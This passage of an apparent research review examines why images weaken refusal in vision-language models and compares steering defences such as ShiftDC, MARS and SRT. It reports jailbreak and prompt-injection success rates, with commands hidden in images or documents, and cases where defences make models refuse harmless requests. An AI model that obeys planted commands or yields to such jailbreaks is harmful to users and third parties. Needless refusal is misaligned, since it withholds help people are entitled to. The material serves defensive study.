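| Jailbreak-related shift removed | 12.4% | 11.7% | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

CMRM's large loss of usefulness suggests that much of the change an image causes is information the model needs. But each team's method did best in its own tests, so the rankings are a poor guide to which explanation is right. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced CMRM, reports that the method cut LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe responses from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%, with minimal effect on its language ability. Zou and colleagues found no loss on MME from ShiftDC. Even in the tests by Wei, Li and colleagues, ShiftDC worked much better on ShareGPT4V-7B,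 where it cut attack success on HADES from 71.7% to 26.5%.

Removing the jailbreak-related shift left usefulness almost unchanged, partly because harmless requests rarely reached the threshold for correction. When the researchers lowered the threshold to zero, so that the correction applied to any positive shift, LLaVA's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0 to 59.3. This drop is real but modest, so the correction doesn't seem to work simply by making the model unable to use the image.

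### Warnings inside harmful answers

A model that explains how to do something while warning that it is illegal might seem to have recognised the harm. Wei, Li and colleagues found that when requests were openly harmful, 76% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers on HADES and 70% on MM-SafetyBench contained safety warnings. When only the image conveyed the harm, the figures were 69% and 50%.

They identified warnings by searching for a list of words and phrases. Some, such as "illegal" and "unethical", suggest that the model has detected a problem, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", are common in instructions of any kind.

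The researchers' example answer about hacking ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal. But it also uses "it is essential to" when advising the reader to hide the evidence, and the search would count that as a warning too. To interpret the percentages, we would need to know how often the same phrases appear in answers to harmless requests.

Even a real warning may come too late to show whether the model had noticed the harm when it began to answer. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes "delayed safety awareness", in which a VLM starts to comply with a harmful request, then recognises the risk and tries to correct itself. The harmful text it has already written may help cause this, since each new token depends on the text before it. A warning at the end of an answer is therefore as consistent with late recognition as with the hypothesis that the model recognised the harm from the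 start but failed to refuse.

An image can also remove a warning from the model's answer, as the blank canvas did when LLaVA-1.5 answered a request about phishing. This single example proves little, but if the image affected only refusal, we would expect the warning to remain.

### Harm and refusal at the last token

Research on text-only models suggests that detecting harm and refusing are partly separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three language models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers.

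When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the request resembled those of harmful requests it refused, but at the end of the prompt it resembled those of harmless requests it answered. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the later one mainly whether the model is about to refuse.

Both VLM studies took their measurements at the end of the prompt. This is a particular problem for the evidence behind ShiftDC, because its direction runs from harmful text, which the model usually refuses, to harmless text, which it usually answers, so both harm and refusal change along that direction.

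Suppose a hidden state contained only two numbers, one for how harmful the request seems and one for how ready the model is to refuse. Harmful text would be at (1, 1) and harmless text at (0, 0). An image that hid the harm without affecting the readiness to refuse would move a harmful request to (0, 1), while one that left the harm visible but stopped the refusal would move it to (1, 0). In both cases, the cosine similarity between the change and ShiftDC's direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so we can't tell from a high similarity which of the two happened.

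The direction used by Wei, Li and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the requests at both ends are harmful. But it therefore mainly measures refusal, and can't show whether the image also affected the model's recognition of harm.

Zou and colleagues tested recognition more directly by asking several VLMs a yes-or-no question: was each request harmful? The models were less accurate when the request included an image, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy to about the level for text. Zhao and colleagues had asked text-only models a similar question about harmless requests. Moving the hidden state along a harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but moving it along a refusal direction left the answer at no. If VLMs behave similarly, ShiftDC must do more than make refusal more likely, since that alone should not lead to more correct yes answers.

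Research on text also makes it more plausible that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some text jailbreaks weaken the signal for refusal without removing the signal for harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers in five families of language model. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the direction for detecting harm was almost at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal. The paper argues that this is how the model can detect harm in every language but refuse more reliably in some than in others. Images could have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested them.

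A successful probe is still limited evidence that a model recognizes harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes can detect harmfulness even in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. A hidden state can therefore contain information about harm before the model has learned to use it to refuse. If the same is true of VLMs, the probes used by Wei, Li and colleagues may have found information that has little influence on refusal.

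### Can both accounts be right?

The model may miss the harm in some requests and notice it but answer anyway in others. When the typed text is openly harmful, the model can detect the harm without the image, so it plausibly notices and answers anyway. When only the image conveys the harm, the model has to identify what the picture shows and connect it with the text, and it could miss the harm at either step.

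In tests by Wei, Li and colleagues, ShiftDC prevented a smaller share of harmful answers when the harm was in the image than when the text stated it, on both HADES and MM-SafetyBench. On ShareGPT4V-7B with HADES, for example, the shares were 29% and 63%. We might expect the opposite if ShiftDC repaired recognition and recognition failed mainly when the harm was in the image. However, ShiftDC depends on a caption and can't correct for harm that the caption fails to mention, so these results don't rule out a failure of recognition.

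Removing the jailbreak-related shift also worked when only the image conveyed the harm, although the researchers had estimated its direction from openly harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on HADES before and after the correction.

| Model | Harm stated in the text | Harm only in the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 67.0% → 35.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 66.8% → 9.2% |
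| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 67.7% → 3.6% |

A failure to refuse may therefore account for many jailbreaks of both kinds. On LLaVA, the correction left far more harmful answers when the harm was only in the image, possibly because the model had missed it. That difference was smaller on ShareGPT4V and reversed on InternVL. The researchers counted every response not judged harmful as a refusal, so some of the improvement could come from vague answers or misunderstandings.

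The evidence for both accounts comes mostly from small, old models. Wei, Li and colleagues also tried their correction on newer Qwen models, which gave fewer harmful answers to begin with. On openly harmful HADES requests, the correction reduced the attack success rate from 14.9% to 2.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The largest VLM they tested had 19 billion parameters. Outsiders can't test the method on closed models because it needs access to hidden states.

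Most of the ten models tested by Li and colleagues refused much less often when only the picture was harmful. For current models, failing to recognise harm shown only in a picture may therefore matter more than failing to refuse openly harmful text, though some of the pictures may have been ambiguous.

A more direct test would measure the harm and refusal signals separately in a recent VLM, at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. If adding an image weakens the harm signal at the end of the user's request, the model is underrating the harm. If only the refusal signal weakens, the model is detecting the harm but not refusing. Researchers could run the same test on models that refuse more often when a blank canvas is attached, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. In those models, the image should strengthen one or both signals.

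## Do text and images reach the same refusal mechanism?

When a VLM refuses a harmful picture, it may use the same internal mechanism it uses to refuse harmful typed requests, or a separate one learned for images. If the mechanism is shared, developers could improve image refusals by strengthening the link between pictures and a mechanism that already works for text. With separate mechanisms, improving one may not improve the other.

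### How to show that something causes refusal

Researchers often start with a refusal direction. They record the model's hidden state at the end of harmful requests that it refuses and harmless requests that it answers, then average each group. The direction r is

r = (mean refused state − mean answered state) / length of that difference

The refusal direction, r, is a difference of means, calculated like the jailbreak direction but from different groups. Suppose the mean refused state is (5, 1) and the mean answered state is (2, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives r = (1, 0). A request at (4, 3) has a projection of 4 on r. Removing the direction subtracts this projection and leaves (0, 3), while adding two units of r gives (6, 3).

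*Compositional Unalignment* credits Arditi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that removing a refusal direction disables refusal and adding it induces refusal. Later studies found several independent safety directions, so a single refusal direction is a simplification.

A direction that separates refused from answered requests doesn't necessarily cause refusal. If the refused requests mention weapons more often, for example, the direction may partly represent weapons as a topic. *Compositional Unalignment* cites work in which directions taken from probes had no causal effect on refusal.

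To show that the component causes refusal, researchers have to change it and see whether refusal changes. Removing it should make refusals rarer, and adding it should make them more common. A random change of the same size should have neither effect. The model should also still answer ordinary questions, because otherwise the change may simply have damaged it.

### Neurons behind typed refusals

Li and colleagues searched for individual neurons that cause refusal in the ten models whose refusal rates they had compared. A neuron here is a single number the backbone computes at a particular layer. Each model has about a million neurons, too many to test one by one.

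The researchers first screened for neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless requests it answered. This left about 2,000 candidates per model, and they tested up to 500 of the strongest.

They replaced each candidate neuron's activity with its average on safe queries and left the other neurons unchanged. They then measured how much this lowered the probability that a response would open with a refusal, across 250 harmful requests. Setting the neuron to zero could have disrupted the model for reasons unrelated to safety, because zero may be a value the neuron never normally takes. A candidate passed only if its effect clearly exceeded the typical effect of 300 control neurons.

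When one neuron stops contributing, others can compensate, so the researchers held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and ran the whole search again, for three rounds in total. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds.

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, 88 on average, or less than 0.01% of the total. Holding them at their safe averages lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on new requests from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

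In some models, the change affected the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. On a different dataset, the rate of stock refusal phrases from Gemma-4-31B fell by 23.5 points, but the refusal rate as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2 points. On another set of requests, the two measures fell by about the same amount. The search may favour neurons that control wording, because it looks for changes in the probability of the first words of stock refusals.

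### Few visual counterparts

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search with 2,417 harmful images, each paired with the same neutral question. They found between 0 and 9 visual safety neurons per model. Silencing them lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on similar images. On a separate set of images, the largest drop was about 6 points, and some models refused slightly more often. The neurons may therefore respond to features of the original image collection, over 80% of which came from one source.

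The search found no visual safety neurons in two models. This means little for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused fewer than 6% of the images, so there were hardly any refusals to analyze. Gemma-4-31B is better evidence because it refused more than 90% of the images, and still no single neuron passed the test.

The researchers also tested harmful pictures with neutral text. Silencing the text neurons lowered average refusal of these pictures from 65% to 46%. Refusal of harmful typed requests fell from 92% to 49%, averaged over the eight image conditions. Neurons found using only typed requests therefore help models refuse pictures too. On Qwen3.5-9B, silencing them had a larger effect on refusal of pictures (33 points) than of typed requests (8 points). Silencing the visual neurons raised refusal of pictures by an average of 5 points.

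Silencing the text neurons leaves about as many refusals of typed requests as of pictures, so the search must have missed much of what produces refusal even for text. The remaining refusals of pictures could come from what the search missed or from a separate visual mechanism.

### Five directions for text, fifty for images?

Li and colleagues then searched a single layer for the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They removed different numbers of these directions and counted stock refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusal rate.

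| Model | 5 text directions | 50 text directions | 5 visual directions | 50 visual directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5 | −6 | −33 | −53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −7 | −9 | −7 | −42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2 | −7 | −4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −3 | −8 | −13 | −22 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | −48 | −52 | not measured | not measured |

Removing 50 directions had little more effect than removing five for text, but for images the effect kept growing as more were removed. The researchers conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50.

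For text, the effect levels off at five directions, but this does not show that those directions control refusal. Removing them lowered refusal by 7 points or less in four of the five models, so most refusals of typed requests did not depend on them at that layer.

The visual result is also less clear than it looks. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model with a published random comparison, removing 50 random directions lowered refusal of images by 25 points. Removing five visual directions lowered it by 22 points more than removing random ones did, and removing 50 lowered it by 28 points more. Most of the extra drop from removing 50 visual directions instead of five therefore disappears once the effect of random directions is subtracted.

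Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra directions concern safety or whether images need more directions in general. Harmful images also show many different things, such as a weapon, a wound or a drug. A model could represent these along many directions and still use one mechanism to refuse them all.

### Using a text direction on images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction taken from text also works on pictures. They calculated the direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions, keeping only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then gave models pictures to caption and strengthened the component of each hidden state along that direction.

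Harmful pictures usually drew more refusals than harmless ones, but many harmless pictures drew refusals too, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. The researchers found that images share a large component along the refusal direction, regardless of what they show. They estimated this component by averaging the hidden states for 128 randomly coloured images with no meaningful content, then subtracted that average.

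Suppose a harmless picture has a projection of 8 on the refusal direction, a harmful picture has 10, and the coloured images average 9. A rule that pushes every positive projection towards refusal would affect both pictures. Subtracting that average gives −1 and 1, so the rule then affects only the harmful picture. The pictures still differ by 2, so the subtraction adds no information about harm. The method works only if the model already places harmful pictures further towards refusal than harmless ones.

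The finished method, MARS, applies this rule at one chosen layer. The table shows the percentage of pictures refused, first for harmless pictures and then for harmful ones.

| Model | No change | MARS without the subtraction | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
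| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

MARS made every model refuse many more harmful pictures, but it also raised over-refusal by up to 10 points. The subtraction mainly made the method more selective, though it also reduced refusal of harmful pictures on both Qwen models.

LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions, but a direction calculated from those 33 still raised its refusal of harmful pictures by 28 points.

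The captioning test did not show all of the method's side effects. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, scores hardly changed for four models, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal, yet the same model refused to caption only 0.6% of harmless pictures. Either exam questions cause more refusals than captioning does, or the method made the answers worse.

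On HADES pictures with neutral text, MARS raised InternVL 3.5's refusal rate from 16.7% to 88.3%, but a safety classifier rated only 79.8% of the responses as safe. So at least 8% of the responses contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe.

### Does an image normally move a request along the text direction?

MARS shows that amplifying a text refusal direction can make a model refuse pictures. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) studied text refusal directions without amplifying them. They compared the text refusal direction with the average change in hidden state when a harmless image accompanies a prompt, at three layers in each of five VLMs.

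The cosine similarity between the text direction and the image's effect was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35. Squaring that average shows that about 12% of the squared length of the image's effect lies along the text direction. Yin and colleagues put the chance of 15 positive results at about 1 in 33,000, but layers of the same model aren't independent. If we count only the five models, the chance is 1 in 32.

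The overlap seems to matter for refusal. Subtracting the average image effect raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal of jailbreaks from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the text direction also raised refusal on average across the 15 cases, so the direction as used must point towards answering, despite its name. An image therefore seems to move requests partly away from refusal in these models. Subtracting the image effect barely reduced accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though the audit did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

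This appears to conflict with MARS, where images lay towards refusal, but the two studies took different measurements and tested mostly different models. D'Incà and colleagues measured where image inputs lie, while Yin and colleagues measured how far a request moves when an image is added. When a blank canvas was attached, LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, which are in the audit, gave more harmful answers, while Qwen3-VL, which is in the MARS tests, refused more often. The shared image component may point towards refusal in some models and away from it in others, which would help to explain these mixed results.

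### The same picture with different words

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* studies requests in which an image makes harmless-sounding text unsafe. It calls the resulting loss of safety "cross-modal safety drift". In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% when only the image conveyed it.

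Openly harmful wording moved the hidden state much further towards refusal than innocent wording did with the same picture. For 300 pictures, the researchers also compared the two versions on a second axis, which represents other aspects of meaning, and found them close together. A single axis can't capture everything a request means, and harmful words may make the user's intention clearer. Even so, the result suggests that a picture alone activates refusal much less than the same picture with explicit words.

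*V-DEAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video in six models. Harmful video paired with a harmless question moved the models' hidden states towards refusal, but usually less than a harmful typed question did.

One possible reason is that the model attends too little to the dangerous part of a picture. In the drift study, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text tokens, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention on image tokens. These shares are hard to compare because an image can have hundreds or thousands of tokens. If only 1% of them showed the harmful content, 2.98% would be about three times the share they would get if attention were spread evenly across the image.

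The researchers also examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without recognising the danger. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave advice on replacing its components.

### A remedy for the drift

The study's remedy, called SRT, starts from the difference between the model's average hidden state for harmful typed requests that it refuses and its average for risky combinations of text and image that it answers. Adding this difference to the hidden state of a new input makes refusal more likely.

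At some layers, it made the model more likely to refuse almost anything. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was most selective at layer 16, just before the layers most closely tied to refusal (19 to 30), so the researchers added it there. They adjusted it using 300 risky and 217 harmless examples with images, without changing the model's own weights. Unlike MARS, SRT needs harmful multimodal data.

The table shows the share of unsafe responses before and after SRT.

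| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO, composed requests | 46.7% → 19.8% | 68.9% → 23.4% |
| VLSBench, harmful images | 34.1% → 1.5% | 69.4% → 3.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 43.1% → 23.1% | 68.7% → 20.1% |
| *FigStep* | 28.6% → 8.2% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
| HoliSafe, harmful images with harmless text | 92.5% → 64.5% | 96.7% → 64.6% |

The VLSBench result looks especially good partly because the risky training examples came from that benchmark. When the researchers trained on SIUO instead, the VLSBench rates were still only 3.2% and 2.7%. But on HoliSafe, nearly two thirds of responses remained unsafe, though that test used only keywords to identify refusals.

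The study gives no direct figure for over-refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MM-Vet rose slightly, from 64.4 to 65.0, but the harmless training examples also came from MM-Vet. Its scores fell by about 1% or less on MME and L-Bench, which did not supply any of those examples. On SIUO, the share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%. About 80% were safe, so roughly one response in ten was safe but unhelpful.

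None of these tests focuses on harmless questions that look dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely. In one of the study's examples, a picture shows a woman pointing a gun at a man, and the user asks how to communicate clearly under pressure. The original model gives general advice, but with SRT it refuses. It is debatable whether the advice was harmful.

### One mechanism with a weaker connection

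These findings agree better than their headlines suggest. Qwen3-VL-8B appears in the neuron study, the MARS tests and the drift study. Silencing its text neurons lowered its refusal of harmful pictures from 89% to 75%, so pictures already make some use of the text mechanism. Amplifying its text direction raised refusal of harmful pictures from 14% to 79%, so they can make more use of it. (The starting rates differ because one test asked for the steps of an activity and the other for a caption.)

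With the method applied, the model refused only 2% of harmless pictures, so the harm in the picture must have affected which inputs the method pushed. Without this check, the second result would mean little, because a strong enough push can make a model refuse any input.

The most likely explanation is that images can reach the text mechanism but usually activate it less strongly than words do. How well they reach it varies between models. On a test of harmful videos, MARS raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL 3.5. Some models may also have separate visual mechanisms that a search for single neurons can't find.

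Researchers could test this further by removing the text refusal direction while a model processes harmful pictures with neutral text. If the model then answered nearly all of them, and a random change of the same size didn't have this effect, its refusals of pictures would depend on the text mechanism. Its developers could then concentrate on training it to connect harmful content in pictures to its existing refusal mechanism.

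## Which does the model trust when text and image disagree?

Harmful words usually push a model towards refusal more strongly than a harmful picture does. One possible reason is that models trust typed text more than images, but trust can mean two things. A model trusts a channel as evidence if it bases its answers about the world on the channel's content, and as a source of instructions if it obeys the commands it receives there. For example, a model might accept the total on a photographed invoice as correct but not act on a printed order to pay it at once.

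### Believing the text over the picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs 5,500 questions about images. Each question came with a passage that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. The researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text, and studied the cases where those two answers differed. They measured text preference as the share of these cases in which the model gave its text-only answer when it had both sources, excluding cases where its answer matched neither.

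The table shows results for everyday photographs paired with a false passage.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

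Deng and colleagues called this "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Claude Haiku well, but not Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy did not fall. These models all predate 2025.

The prompts already warned that the text might contain errors, so a lack of warning can't explain the results. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Further training worked much better. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with false or irrelevant passages, raised its accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3%.

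An attacker can exploit misplaced trust in text without asking for anything forbidden. In one task, models identified a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, which the owner of a phishing site can fill with misleading names. False HTML cut the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, from 87% to 41%, but barely changed GPT-4o's.

Other models favour the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with a caption about a cat, and asked four open models to report one or the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption than when asked for the picture, because the picture interfered with their answers. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced, except on two collections of low-resolution images, where it had trouble reporting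 the picture.

The models had encoded both sources. Linear probes could recover the picture's label and the caption's label from the hidden states, and by the last layers they could also detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the two matched. The models had trouble selecting the source that the user had asked about. Hua and colleagues found a few attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that helped with this selection. Amplifying one of them in Qwen2.5-VL improved its reports of both pictures and captions in nearly all the collections.

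### How strong evidence can look like bias

A model may follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text is stronger evidence in that case. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated these two explanations. They gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. They then blurred the image and replaced words in the passage, each at six levels, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

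They express a model's preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. Zero means that the model finds both answers equally likely, a positive number favours the text and a negative one favours the image. Their rule is

log-odds = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

The prior is the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question. The researchers estimated each source's evidence from the model's answers when it received that source alone. The weights are the same for every question in a dataset, and their ratio measures the model's bias towards one source.

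Suppose the text evidence is 2.5 with a weight of 0.6, the image evidence is −1.0 with a weight of 1, and the prior is 0.3. The log-odds are

1.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.8

and the probability of the text's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 69%

This model favours the text's answer even though it gives images more weight, because the text evidence is 2.5 times as strong as the image evidence. If blurring the image reduces its evidence to −0.2, the probability of the text's answer rises to 83%. If scrambling the passage instead reduces the text evidence to 0.5, that probability falls to 40%, and the model favours the image's answer.

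Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted each model's preferences when both were degraded. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A simpler rule, that the model follows the source it is more confident about, did much worse for all four. So the models seem to blend the two sources rather than choose between them.

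On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, partly because the passage states its answer, whereas the model has to work out the answer from the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight on all three datasets, but still leaned towards the text on one of them. Much of the apparent over-reliance on text may therefore come from tests in which the text is clearer than the image. These results are for small open models and measure the probabilities of two given answers rather than what the models would write freely.

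Other experiments fit this account. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) reports that when image and text conflict, blurring the image makes Qwen3 much more likely to give the text's answer instead of the image's. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when a prompt misstates how many objects are in a picture, models stop correcting the error as the number of objects grows. Larger numbers of objects are harder to count, so the image probably provides weaker evidence.

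### The same passage, typed or printed in an image

A fairer comparison uses the same words in both channels. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) first found facts on which a model gave the same answer five times from memory. They then gave it a passage contradicting that answer, either as typed text or as an image of that text, and checked whether all three of its responses followed the passage.

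On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image than when it was typed. Most of the differences were small, but on one dataset Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the typed version. Both LLaVA models followed typed text more often on both datasets. Given two contradictory passages, one typed and one in an image, many models reversed their preference when the order of the passages changed.

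The way software prepares an image can change whether a model favours text or images. Qwen2.5-VL slightly favoured passages in images, but strongly favoured typed ones when the researchers divided and resized its images the way LLaVA does. We therefore can't say that a model trusts text or images more without also describing the test.

### Whose instructions are printed in an image?

When instructions conflict, developers can at least specify which source the model should follow by using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources. *Seeing Through Conflicts* credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024), who ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs such as a fetched web page.

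OpenAI (2025) sets out a similar chain of command in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each has a level of authority (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then guideline, with the model ignoring untrusted data by default.

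Words in an image have no natural place in a ranking of inputs by trust. If a student uploads a photograph of a homework question without comment, the words in it are the user's request. If someone uploads a letter and asks for a translation, the words are text to translate, even if they include orders. A screenshot of a web page may contain a command that a stranger planted there. The image alone often doesn't show which case applies, so the model has to infer this from the typed text and the setting. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) tests this ability by printing a task in an image and asking the model to transcribe it, which the model should do without carrying out the task.

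Under OpenAI's default, a command printed in an image has no authority of its own if the image counts as untrusted data. *Seeing Through Conflicts* instead told models in its experiments to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. This makes sense for jailbreaks, since the user supplied the image and shouldn't gain anything by moving a request into it. But it would also give a command planted by a stranger the same authority as the user's own words.

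Models don't reliably put the system message above the user's request, even when the system message states a rule explicitly. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), rules about images were the hardest for nearly all of the 16 models tested. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 22.2 on these rules when the user's request agreed with them and 1.4 when it didn't. Its score on formatting rules fell just as steeply, from 35.7 to 1.2, so this weakness isn't specific to images.

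### How often do models obey text in images?

When a typed instruction conflicts with one printed in an image, models usually obey the typed one. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model can't follow together, such as replying in French and in German. They typed one instruction from each pair, printed the other and varied the order. There was no system message, so neither instruction outranked the other.

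All six models almost always followed an instruction when it was the only one, whether it was typed or printed in the image. When the two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the typed instruction as the printed one, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. Each model gave 420 responses, so Kimi-K2.6 followed the printed instruction about once.

The researchers attribute this preference to instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions using mostly typed examples. They tested four models before and after this training with prompt injections (commands planted by a third party). For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% for typed commands, but only from 0% to 4.8% for commands in images. The researchers then trained three other models on harmless instructions printed in images. The success rate of injections in images rose by 13 to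 19 points, although the training data contained no attacks. This is good evidence that how readily a model obeys commands in text or images depends on the instructions it has learned to follow in that form.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues used this preference as a defence by converting untrusted text into images before the model receives it. Against seven standard attacks in user-supplied documents, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 75.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% on Grok 4.3. With the defence in place, a pool of attacks from human experts and automated searches still compromised 9.5% of cases on a set of banking tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

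The type of command matters too. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in 191 documents and told six models to treat the documents as untrusted. The commands asked the model to add a marker to its answer, put the answer in a particular format or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often each model obeyed, first with the document as text and then as page images.

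| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

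Every model obeyed less often when the document was an image, but Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed commands to replace its answer more than three quarters of the time. Its rate of adding a marker was low, but when Liu and colleagues put the command on a separate page and worded it to refer to the user's question, the model added the marker correctly more than half the time.

The models could often transcribe a printed command and identify it as a command without obeying it, so poor reading doesn't explain all the failed attacks. Qwen3-VL-8B was also far more likely to obey a typed transcript of a page than the page itself.

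### From trust to jailbreaks

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues argue that jailbreaks that use images can succeed even if models obey printed instructions less than typed ones, because refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours and both are weaker for images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on harmful requests.

A jailbreak also doesn't need the image to have any authority. In *FigStep*, the model can obey the typed instruction and use the image only as material, and the attack worked much less often without that instruction. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that models obeyed harmless commands more often on the same pages if the user authorised them. The typed text in *FigStep* may work by giving this kind of permission, but that is still an inference.

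*Seeing Through Conflicts* provides more direct evidence that a weak instruction hierarchy contributes to jailbreaks. It trained Qwen3-VL models to put system messages above conflicting user requests. The training used simple constraints, such as the number of paragraphs, and no safety data. On the 4B version, a system message with safety rules reduced the success rate of *FigStep* from 28.0% to 13.8%. Adding training in which half of the user requests were typed and half were in images reduced it to zero. For requests split between text and image, the safety message alone had little effect (29.0% to 27.0%), but adding the training reduced the rate to 5.4%.

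The results were less consistent when the models also had to decode mirrored text. Among the requests that the 8B version decoded, the success rate was 10.6% with the safety message alone and 15.3% after the training. However, the trained model decoded more requests, so the two rates cover different sets of requests.

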